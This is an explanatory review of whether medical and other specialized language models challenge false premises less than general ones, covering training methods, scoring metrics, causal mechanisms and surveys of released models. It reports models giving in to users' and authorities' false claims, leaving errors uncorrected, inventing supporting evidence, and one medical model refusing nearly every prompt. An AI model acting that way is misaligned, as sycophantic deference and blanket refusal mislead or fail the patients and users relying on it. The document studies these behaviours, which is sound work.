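# Does domain specialization make language models less skeptical of false premises?

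## Specialized models and what it means to doubt a premise

A specialized language model is a general language model that has had further training on one field's text, questions or tasks. Developers have made such models for medicine, law, finance and programming, usually hoping they will give better answers than general models of similar size. Some of the questions people ask these models rest on false assumptions. For example, someone may ask how many days of amoxicillin will clear her mother's flu. Amoxicillin treats bacterial infections, and flu is viral, so a useful reply would point out the mistake instead of giving a number of days. Researchers disagree about whether specialized training makes a model more or less likely to do this, partly because studies have measured different behaviors in models built in different ways.

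### How a general model becomes a specialized one

An assistant such as ChatGPT begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one family of open models. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then another 100 billion that taught it to handle long documents. Post-training had three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learned to favor the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement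 learning, its own answers received scores, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. All the pretraining stages together took roughly 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. If so, further training could change how often a model objects to a mistake without changing what it has learned about the subject.

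Specialization repeats one or more of these stages with a field's own material. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe three routes in medicine. Continued pretraining keeps the next-token objective but uses medical text; the developers of EHR-R1, for instance, used 3.5 million patient records. Supervised fine-tuning uses worked questions and answers. Clinicians write the best of these, but their time is expensive, so many developers have a stronger general model write the answers instead. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a widespread method, most prominent in mathematics, in which a simple rule-based program checks each answer. Multiple-choice exam questions suit this method because the program only has to compare a letter with the answer key, but it cannot reward an objection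 to the question.

Google developed MedGemma, a family of medical models, from its general model Gemma 3. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the text-only version with 27 billion parameters received medical post-training but no further pretraining. Its training questions included about 183,000 from Indian medical entrance exams, about 9,000 in the style of the American licensing exam, and 200,000 written by a large general assistant. That assistant was also the teacher whose answers MedGemma learned to reproduce. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer method, in which the developers started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, a finished assistant, trained a separate specialist for each category of medical task, and distilled the specialists into one model. Other medical models start from a raw text predictor. Here, "base model" means whichever model the developers started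 from, although many papers reserve the term for the raw predictor.

A general model does not count as specialized here if it has only been given a medical search tool or a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) telling it to act as a doctor. Ren and colleagues class both as training-free methods because the model's parameters stay frozen. Removing the tool or prompt restores the original behavior. Such additions can still affect a model's behavior considerably. The developers of MedGemma gave the general models in their comparison a line such as "You are a helpful medical assistant" because they had found that it could improve performance. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a carefully written system prompt to make models decline unanswerable questions more often. If a study gives the specialized model one prompt and the general model another,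 its results cannot show that training caused the difference.

### Four behaviors that studies run together

The flu question tests whether a model challenges a false premise, meaning that it calls the premise false, doubtful or unsupported. Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted its presupposition. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) note in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that people scrutinize presuppositions less than direct assertions, because the speaker presents them as shared background. They gave three models 1,104 German prompts, each falsely presupposing that a politician had been active at another party's conference, and sorted the replies by whether they accepted the presupposition, rejected it or were too vague to classify. GPT-4o rejected it in 84% of replies and Mistral-7B in 2%. About a third of Llama-3-8B's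 replies were too vague to classify, so a low challenge rate does not by itself mean that a model accepted the premise.

Failing to challenge a false premise doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge either. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), Minerva-7B got 18 of 25 facts wrong when the prompt presupposed a falsehood, but only one to four of the same facts wrong under other framings. Deciding what counts as a challenge also takes some judgment. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) separates blunt phrases such as "is false" from softer ones such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". When users mentioned a false statement while asking for resources, 29% of the replies mixed pushback with affirmation. A study with 300 people indicated that replies this ambiguous may fail to correct the error.

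Suppose instead that the daughter pastes in a leaflet of mostly sound advice that includes the claim that amoxicillin cures flu, and asks for a summary. The model would have to notice the false claim even though she hasn't asked about amoxicillin, and a summary that repeats the claim is in one sense faithful. A model that does well on questions might therefore do badly here. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports similar experiments, in which models pushed back less on a false statement that the user attributed to a textbook than on one attributed to a friend. But the statement was still in the user's own short message, where it is presumably easier to notice than on page four of a leaflet.

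A model that replies "I cannot advise on doses, please ask her doctor" has abstained, meaning that it has declined to give a definite answer. The daughter still thinks that antibiotics cure flu. A model that tells her amoxicillin will not help, and then suggests rest, fluids and a call to the doctor about antiviral drugs, has challenged the premise and answered what she needed to know. Some tests score the two replies the same. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that refrains from answering directly as abstention, including one that points out what is wrong with the question. False premises are one of six kinds of problem in their benchmark. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also lists refuting the query as a way of abstaining.

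Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives a reason to distinguish them. Wagner tested whether the confidence of five small models could separate real Reddit questions with a false presupposition from an equal number without one. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that abstains when its confidence is low would therefore tend to answer the flu question as readily as a question with a true premise.

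A model can keep or abandon a correct answer under pushback only in a second turn of conversation. For example, the model says that amoxicillin does not act on viruses, and the daughter replies that she is sure it does. If the model then moves toward her belief without new evidence, it is being sycophantic. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine models faced three turns of such pressure from a patient with a mistaken idea of the diagnosis, and on average they adopted the patient's idea 23% of the time. Research on sycophancy has mostly looked at this kind of giving in. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 44 covered open capitulation on a checkable matter, while 11 covered leaving a user's flawed premise or error uncorrected. A sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles false premises, especially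 as benchmarks can disagree. The review points to one that ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another that ranks it as the least.

The two can get mixed up in a single experiment. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), some of the pushback involved telling models that their friends disagreed, and models replied that they had no friends. The first round of grading counted replies like these as abandoned answers. On a second pass, between 50% and 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, turned out to be objections to the premise of the pushback.

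Hallucination, or stating falsehoods, is another separate outcome, although it often accompanies an unchallenged premise. If the model tells the daughter that a common course of amoxicillin lasts seven days, it has said nothing false, but it has not corrected her mistake. A reply can also reject the premise and then invent a clinical trial to support the rejection. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave models requests for recommendations with flawed premises, such as a demand for a book in large type when the catalog lists no type sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-122B detected the flaw at nearly the same rate (58.0% and 59.8% of requests), but 13.2% of Claude's replies contained severe fabrication, compared with 1.8% of Qwen's.

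### Counting misses and false alarms

A test of doubt needs true premises as well as false ones. The challenge rate is the share of false premises that a model challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true premises it challenges. The model's score is the challenge rate minus the false-alarm rate, which ranges from −1 to 1. A model that challenges every false premise and no true one scores 1, and a model that challenges both equally often scores 0. The same subtraction works for tests of abstention. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model running on the user's own device abstained on 30.9% of 110 false-premise questions and 0.7% of 150 answerable ones, a difference of about 30 percentage points.

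Many papers report F1 instead. Precision is the share of the model's challenges that land on a false premise, recall is another name for the challenge rate, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model challenges every premise on a test with 100 false premises and 100 true ones, a user learns nothing from it about which premises are false. Its recall and false-alarm rate are both 1, so the difference between them is 0. But half of its challenges are right, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, which looks like moderate skill.

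Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything. If a share b of the premises is false, a model that challenges every premise scores 2b/(1 + b). That is 0.67 on the balanced test and 0.95 on one where nine premises in ten are false, so F1 is least trustworthy on a benchmark where most premises are false.

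Real models can come close to this. Wagner instructed two models to point out any false assumption instead of answering, and tested them on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions. Without the instruction, neither model openly contested any of the false premises. In a further run, Wagner added the instruction only to questions selected by a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. The F1 scores below are calculated from Wagner's rates.

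| Model | Challenge rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that challenges everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction on every question | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction where the probe flags a problem | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction on every question | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction where the probe flags a problem | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

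Challenging everything scores a higher F1 than every real run in the table. The probe lowers both models' F1 but improves their results when measured by the difference.

The difference treats a miss and a false alarm as equally serious and ignores how often false premises occur. About a quarter of the questions in the Reddit collection rest on one. At that rate, roughly seven in ten of the challenges from Llama with the blanket instruction would be to sound questions. The difference also doesn't show how a model got its score. Signal detection theory, which Laubrock applies to language models, separates a judge's sensitivity (how well it tells the cases apart) from its criterion (how readily it gives one answer over the other). Specialization could change either. A medical model that challenges fewer premises of every kind has shifted its criterion, while one that confuses true and false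 premises more often has lost sensitivity. A reader needs the rates of both misses and false alarms to tell which has happened, and also needs to know whether the graders counted refusals as challenges. If they did, a medical model that refuses almost everything, like one in the surveys, would appear to have a perfect challenge rate. Calibrated doubt means challenging premises about as often as they are false, with few misses and few false alarms.

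### Three designs

A survey of released models gives the same test to many models, some specialized and some general. It takes little effort and shows how models already available to the public behave. It cannot show that specialization causes the differences, because a medical model and a general one usually also differ in size, age and base model. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found other faults in published comparisons of medical models. One team fine-tuned its own model on an exam dataset and compared it with a rival that was only prompted. Comparisons commonly used a single prompt format for every model, although wording strongly affects how models respond, and none of the papers they checked had tested whether chance could explain the gains.

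A matched comparison tests a specialized model against its own base model, so differences in size or architecture can't explain the results. Jeong and colleagues did this for ten medical language models, choosing the best prompt for each model separately and resampling the results to measure uncertainty. They tested accuracy on medical questions, but the design works just as well for testing whether models doubt false premises. It measures the combined effect of all the further training and can't isolate the effect of any one part. A developer may have added journal articles, exam questions and general chat data together, or may have disclosed nothing about the training data, as with OpenBioLLM. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) makes the same point about ten public pairs of raw and instruction-trained models, in which the measured internal changes differed in direction.

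The type of base model also matters. Meditron-70B is based on Llama-2-70B, which had no assistant training, while Med42-v2-70B is based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which did. If Med42 challenged fewer premises than its base model, the medical material might be the cause, or the extra training might have weakened habits from the assistant training regardless of its content.

Controlled training can separate such explanations. Researchers train several copies of the same model, vary one ingredient, and test before and after. *Where and What to Reward?* uses one reinforcement learning recipe across several base models and varies only the source of the questions and the kind of reward. Laubrock added 2,000 correct judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news text to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed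 on chat messages, so accurate labels for one kind of text made the model worse at judging another.

To test whether specialization makes a model less likely to challenge false premises, experiments must compare the specialized model with a copy that got the same amount of training on general material. Otherwise, further training on any subject could explain a drop in challenges. Such experiments also tend to use small open models and short training runs, so an effect found with 2,000 training examples may not carry over to a model like MedGemma, whose developers used nearly 400,000 medical questions.

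## Why specialized training could weaken doubt, and why it could strengthen it

A model that tells the daughter how many days of amoxicillin to give may have failed to notice that antibiotics don't treat flu, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. A challenge requires both noticing the error and mentioning it, so its probability is a product:

P(challenge) = P(notice) × P(say so, once noticed)

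Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a general assistant detects 60% of the false premises in a set of medical questions and points out 80% of those it detects. It therefore points out 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of all the false premises. After its developer trains it on medicine, it detects 80% but points out only half of those, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the total. The specialized model has more medical knowledge but points out fewer false premises. To match the general assistant, it would have to point out 60% of those it detects.

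In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) similarly divide honesty into self-knowledge (recognizing what the model does and doesn't know) and self-expression (faithfully stating what it does know). They cite several studies in which models had the relevant knowledge but failed to express it.

The product applies only to false premises. A model can also object when there is no error to notice. One model, given Wagner's blanket instruction to contest false assumptions, replied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

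### What models do with facts they know

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested three models on positions that German parties gave to an official voting-advice tool before the 2024 European elections. They asked about each position directly, in a positive and a negative form, and also through loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that a party held a view it in fact opposed. They put each question to each model three times. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the premise in only 38.1% of its replies to the loaded ones. Ignorance explains part of the gap, but even when GPT-4o had answered the direct questions about a position correctly all six times, it rejected the false premise in all three replies only 53% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the most common outcome on positions it had also answered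 correctly all six times was to accept the false premise in all three replies.

A correct answer to a direct question shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it used that knowledge to check the loaded question. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* kept the fact, the question and the invitation to correct the same, and changed only how the prompt asserted the falsehood. The large differences in Minerva-7B's errors therefore can't come from some facts being harder than others. The model also correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

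*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example in which a model never starts to check a premise. A word problem left out the price of some goods. When the question began by mentioning that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined from the information given. When the question began with an invented price of $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. The invented price supplied the missing information that had prompted the objection. The flu question isn't missing information of that kind either, since it names a drug and an illness and asks for a standard quantity.

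The form of the request also matters. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) embeds false claims in routine tasks, such as a request to analyze why interest rate cuts took Bitcoin past $200,000 in 2024, and reports that such requests suppress corrections the models could otherwise make. Specialized training also contains many routine tasks, such as summarizing a patient record or choosing an exam option.

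### When errors are rare in the training data

Exam writers check their questions, and journals edit what they publish. A model trained on such text would seldom meet a premise that turned out to be false, and might come to expect that premises in the field are true. Bayes' rule shows how much such an expectation can matter:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the premise is false than if it is true. Suppose a question contains a clue with a likelihood ratio of 50. If 5% of premises are false, the clue raises the odds that this one is false from 5:95 to 250:95, a probability of 72%. If only 0.1% are false, the clue raises the odds from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. Given the same clue, an ideal reasoner that objects whenever a premise is more likely false than true would object in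 the first case but not the second.

The model would be right not to object on the exam, where about 95 in 100 such objections would be false alarms. This becomes a problem if the model also expects true premises in patients' questions, which no editor has checked.

Both the 0.1% and the carrying over are assumptions, though. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as a standard for how much a model should update, without assuming that models follow it, and they cite earlier work in which models often departed from it. A short period of further training might also do little to change an expectation that the base model formed over trillions of tokens.

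### Trust in professional sources

Medical texts present guidelines and expert opinions in confident, professional prose, and the right answer to a training question usually agrees with them. A model could therefore learn to treat professional wording as a sign of truth. If so, it would accept the leaflet's claim about amoxicillin more readily than the same mistake in the daughter's own words.

General models already respond to the apparent reliability of a source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad took multiple-choice questions that four models (two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic) answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the sentence attributed it to a credible source, such as a textbook, than when the user presented it as their own belief. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.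 When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy on factual questions is a failure of ordinary updating, in which the model gives an assertion more weight than the evidence for it deserves. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to give answers that please the user. But when the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false belief still shifted the models' answers by a similar amount.

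They also found that models that accept wrong suggestions more often tend to accept correct ones more often too. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had got wrong, each paired with a suggestion of the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trusted source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

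To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 weights in each of two small open models, then set those weights to zero. The models gave in to users less but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed largely intact. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors depend partly, but not entirely, on the same weights.

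Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, emphasize the difference between how models respond to endorsement by a source and by a user. In seven of eight models, a note saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers. They also found one direction in the models' internal activations associated with endorsement by a source and another associated with endorsement by a user. In three models, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. Yet the two directions were nearly parallel. Kumar and Chopra suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that a large common component represents any endorsement and a small remainder depends on who made it. If so, training on clinical documents could make a model more credulous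 about documents without making it more sycophantic toward patients, and a sycophancy test would miss the change.

A user's claimed expertise can make a model more likely to give in to a false medical claim. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 consumer health questions. In each trial, a user made a false medical claim while presenting as a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. When the user challenged a correct answer that the model had given, the odds of the model giving in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. Claiming to be a nurse raised the odds by only 23%, while claiming to be a medical student more than doubled them (an odds ratio of 2.19).

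The models gave in to physicians in 9.01% of trials and to laypeople in 5.05%, a difference of about four percentage points, so the odds ratio of 2.62 can make the effect sound larger than it is. The raw rates imply an odds ratio of about 1.9. The 2.62 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences among questions and among the language models. When the false claim came with the original question, which is closer to a false premise, the odds ratio was 1.83, and the raw rates were 2.91% for physicians and 2.01% for laypeople.

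Other signs of authority had less consistent effects. Fabricated citations doubled the odds that a model gave in when several accompanied the original question, but halved the odds when they came after the model had answered. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models and found that the models spent more of it evaluating the user's claim and evidence when the citations came after the answer. That fits the idea that a model catches more false claims when something prompts it to check.

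All three studies tested general models, which already tend to defer to professional sources, so specialization could plausibly strengthen that tendency, but the studies don't show that it does. Some deference is also sensible, because a physician's claim about medicine is more likely to be true than a stranger's.

### Practice at answering without the knowledge

Suppose a medical dataset contains a question about a rare enzyme deficiency that the base model has no information about. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the right answer anyway. Several researchers have conjectured that this teaches a model to answer even when it has no basis for an answer. If so, the model would presumably also answer questions that have no correct answer.

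Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture in a controlled experiment on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each factual question repeatedly, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as they learned them, their accuracy on other questions fell. After long training, the copy trained only on unknown facts correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions the original model had answered correctly every time. A copy trained only on facts the original model had always answered correctly scored 98.4% on the same kind of question.

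The damage extended to unrelated subjects. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was learning to give ungrounded answers. When they changed the target answer for unknown facts to "I don't know", the model answered fewer test questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8% however long the training ran. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training continued. The experiments covered one model and included no false premises.

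*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies that also found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, in both long-form writing and ordinary instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant. This complicates the explanation because it looks more like new facts interfering with old ones than a general willingness to answer.

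Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the two explanations against each other. They first reproduced the original effect in newer models. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. They then invented places and assigned each to a country, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so they should have done equal harm if the cause was a habit of ungrounded answering. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by 0 to 4 points when they were random identifiers.

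Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues therefore attribute most of the damage to interference between similar facts. In their mathematical account, the chance of forgetting an old fact is roughly

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where g is a decreasing function, m is how far the old answer leads its nearest rival, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in the model's representations. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Forgetting therefore grows with the amount of new material only to the extent that the material resembles what the model already knows. The formula predicts which facts suffer most and doesn't give exact rates.

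Interference could be a particular problem in medicine because many drug and disease names are similar, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test it there. It would make a specialized model worse at detecting errors, since a model that can no longer recall what amoxicillin treats cannot detect the false premise in the flu question. Kaplan and colleagues' results don't completely rule out the answering habit, because they measured whether a model still correctly answered questions it used to get right. A model could keep all those answers while becoming more likely to answer questions whose premises it should challenge.

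### Losing the habit of objecting

If further training can disrupt facts a model has already learned, it might also disrupt learned behaviors. An assistant's post-training may include examples of correcting a user's mistake. Further training on thousands of medical questions, each followed by a direct answer, adjusts the same parameters and could weaken what the model learned from those examples. This could happen to Med42 but not to Meditron, because only Med42 started from a model already trained as an assistant.

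The work on forgotten facts supports this only by analogy, and part of it suggests the opposite. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model solely on facts it already knew, its other knowledge stayed stable, so further training does not necessarily cause forgetting. When they added new facts, they reduced the loss of old ones from about 15 points to 2 by using self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. If the earlier copy were a good assistant, the same penalty might preserve its tendency to object to false premises, but the experiment did not measure this.

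### More knowledge should make errors easier to spot

Specialized training could also make a model more skeptical of false premises. Correcting a mistake about amoxicillin requires knowing what the drug does, and medical training is supposed to supply that knowledge. Even exam questions include many false claims, in the form of wrong options that the model learns not to choose, and the worked answers often explain why those options are wrong.

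The German study offers some evidence that models reject false premises more often when they know the relevant facts. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in all three replies on 85% of items where at most one of its six direct answers was right, 41% where two or three were right, and 31% where four or five were. Where all six were right, the most common outcome was rejection in all three replies. For Llama-3-8B, rejections outweighed acceptances on 20% of items about the least known facts and 52% of items about the best known. Mistral-7B showed no such clear improvement. However, Lachenmaier and colleagues compared different facts within each model, and a well-known position may also be one that people often dispute. GPT-4o was more likely to reject false claims about the far-right AfD even when its knowledge was weak. Adding knowledge to a model might therefore have a smaller effect than these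 comparisons suggest.

Knowledge can help a model notice a false premise and also give a better correction. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) scored separately whether models flagged a false premise and whether they reached the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. A patient who learns that her treatment plan is based on a mistake still needs to know what to do instead, and a model specialized in medicine should be better able to tell her.

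How much knowledge specialization adds depends on the method. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that fine-tuning taught a model new facts slowly, but could help it use knowledge that it already had but recalled unreliably. They trained one copy of the model on facts that it answered correctly only some of the time, and another on facts that it always got right. On new questions that the original model answered correctly only some of the time, the first copy scored 69.9% and the second 60.1%. A modest amount of medical training might similarly help a model that is only sometimes right about which infections are viral.

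In the Bayesian example, better knowledge amounts to a stronger clue, but it would have to be much stronger to offset a large drop in the prior. If training lowered the model's prior probability of a false premise from one in twenty to one in a thousand, a clue would have to favor falsity by about 2,600 to 1, up from 50 to 1, to bring the probability back to 72%. That may be realistic for glaring errors. A trained physician needs no other evidence to reject the idea that amoxicillin cures flu, but might need more to reject a slightly wrong dose.

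### Telling the explanations apart

Any of the four reasons for harm could explain a fall in the challenge rate, so telling them apart requires testing for an effect that only one of them predicts.

| Explanation | Observation that would favor it over the others |
|---|---|
| Errors are rare in the training data | False alarms fall along with challenges, and adding a small share of false premises to the same data reverses both changes |
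| Trust in professional sources | The model accepts more false claims in a guideline's wording or from a physician, while its response to the same claims in casual wording barely changes |
| Practice at answering without the knowledge | The harm grows with the share of training facts that the base model did not know, and vanishes when the model trains on an equal amount of familiar medical material |
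| Loss of assistant training | Challenges also fall outside the field, and they fall as much after equal training on general questions with straight answers |
| More knowledge | The model answers more direct questions correctly and challenges the matching false premises more often, with no rise in false alarms |

Several of these effects could occur in one model and cancel out. For example, a model might notice more errors but mention a smaller share of them, leaving its challenge rate unchanged. Reinforcement learning could also discourage objections, whatever the model knows, if the scoring rule gives credit only for answers.

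Researchers can partly separate these effects by asking about each fact in more than one way, before and after the specialized training. A direct question shows whether the model knows the fact, and researchers can also probe the model's activations for signs of that knowledge. A question with a false premise shows whether the model uses the knowledge to object, and a version with a true premise shows whether it objects when it shouldn't. If the direct answers improve but the model challenges false premises no more often, the training has probably made it less likely to check premises or to mention the errors it finds.

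## Surveys that set medical models against general ones

Most of the evidence that medical models are more credulous than general ones comes from surveys of released models. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai published the largest in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to a University of Nebraska Medical Center commentary on it, *Large language models and misinformation*, the medical models performed consistently worse than the general ones. Two surveys from 2025, one of hallucination and one of how well models detect false answers, reached similar conclusions. But in all three, the medical models differed from the general ones in more than their medical training.

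### False advice in discharge notes

Omar and colleagues sent 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. (Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives lower figures, nine models and more than a million prompts.) Some of the claims were in real discharge notes, the summaries hospitals write when patients leave. Two physicians added one invented recommendation to each note, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding, inflamed esophagus. Physicians also selected 140 health myths from more than 760 forum posts and wrote 300 short clinical scenarios containing misinformation.

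The basic prompt, which Science-Based Medicine reproduces, asked the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. Because the prompt asked about errors, accepting an incorrect recommendation mostly reflects a failure to detect the error. The study didn't test whether a model would object without being asked, for example while summarizing the note. If medical training mainly makes models less likely to correct errors unprompted, this design would miss the effect.

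Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with the basic prompt, the models accepted 32% of the false claims overall, 46.1% of those in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Across all sources, GPT-4o accepted only 10.6%, but Gemma-3-4B, which is also a general model but a small one, accepted more than 60%.

MediPhi, a medical model, accepted 0% of the false recommendations, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Every item contained a false claim, so the acceptance rate can't distinguish these refusals from good judgment. If MediPhi also refused to assess sound notes, and each refusal counted as a warning, its challenge rate minus its false-alarm rate would be about 0. A model that accepted 10.6% of the false recommendations, as GPT-4o did, and wrongly flagged a hypothetical 20% of the sound notes would score 0.894 − 0.2 = 0.69. Taking MediPhi's 0%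 at face value would also make medical models as a group look more skeptical than they were.

Omar and colleagues had a partial safeguard against this. They separately asked whether each prompt contained a logical fallacy, and *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how they combined the two results in a geometric mean. If a is the share of false claims that a model accepts and d is the share of fallacies that it detects, the combined score is

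√((1 − a) × d)

GPT-4o detected 89.7% of the fallacies, so its score is √(0.894 × 0.897), or 0.90. A model that answers nothing would score 0 if its refusals count as missed fallacies. But the fallacy task had its own false alarms, with some models flagging up to 62% of the basic prompts as fallacious. A model can therefore be quick to criticize an argument and still accept a false medical claim.

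### How much the clinical wording matters

The claims behind the 46.1% and 8.9% figures were different, although some accounts of the study treat the gap as the effect of putting the same claims into clinical language. The Reddit posts contained common rumors, including one about inserting garlic rectally, and the models' training data probably included debunkings of many of them. The physicians' claims were newly invented, and some sounded harmless, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the clinical scenarios, although physicians had written those too.

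Omar and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by attaching different arguments to the same claims. Saying that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience endorsed the recommendation raised acceptance from 32% to 35%. A warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences raised it to 34%, while an appeal to popularity lowered it to about one in eight. The endorsement made no material difference to acceptance of claims from Reddit. These changes are much smaller than the 37-point gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts, so the content of the claims probably explains much of that gap.

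Stronger evidence suggests that professional documents can suppress models' doubt. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 clinical questions and the reports of the randomized trials that answered them. They replaced the treatment in the questions and reports with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Nine models could then answer that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

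The models chose "uncertain" more often when they saw the altered question alone. When they also saw the altered reports, they mostly treated the bowling ball or poison as they had treated the original drug. Telling the models to act as experienced clinicians made no difference. Telling them to be skeptical helped somewhat, but even then, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised no model's rate of "uncertain" answers by more than 13 percentage points on average. The reports supplied apparent evidence as well as professional wording, so the experiment can't show that style alone caused the deference. In some cases, a model's written reasoning included doubts that cocaine could be part of an HIV treatment, or reinterpreted a SIM card as some kind of absorbable medical material.

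All but one of these nine were general models, so the deference can't be peculiar to medical training.

### Hallucination scores for eleven models

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. In the November 2025 version, the median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Medical models such as MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

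The survey used the Mann–Whitney test to check whether the gap could be due to chance. The test pairs each general model with each medical model and counts the pairs in which the general model scores higher. Seven general and four medical models make 28 pairs, and the general model scored higher in 27, so the test statistic U is 27. In the one exception, the best medical model must have scored higher than the worst general one.

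If medical training were unrelated to the scores, any four of the 11 ranked models would be equally likely to be the medical ones. There are 330 ways to choose four models from 11. One of them gives the general models all 28 wins and one gives them 27. Two more are equally lopsided in favor of the medical models, so the probability of a result at least this extreme is

p = 4/330 ≈ 0.012

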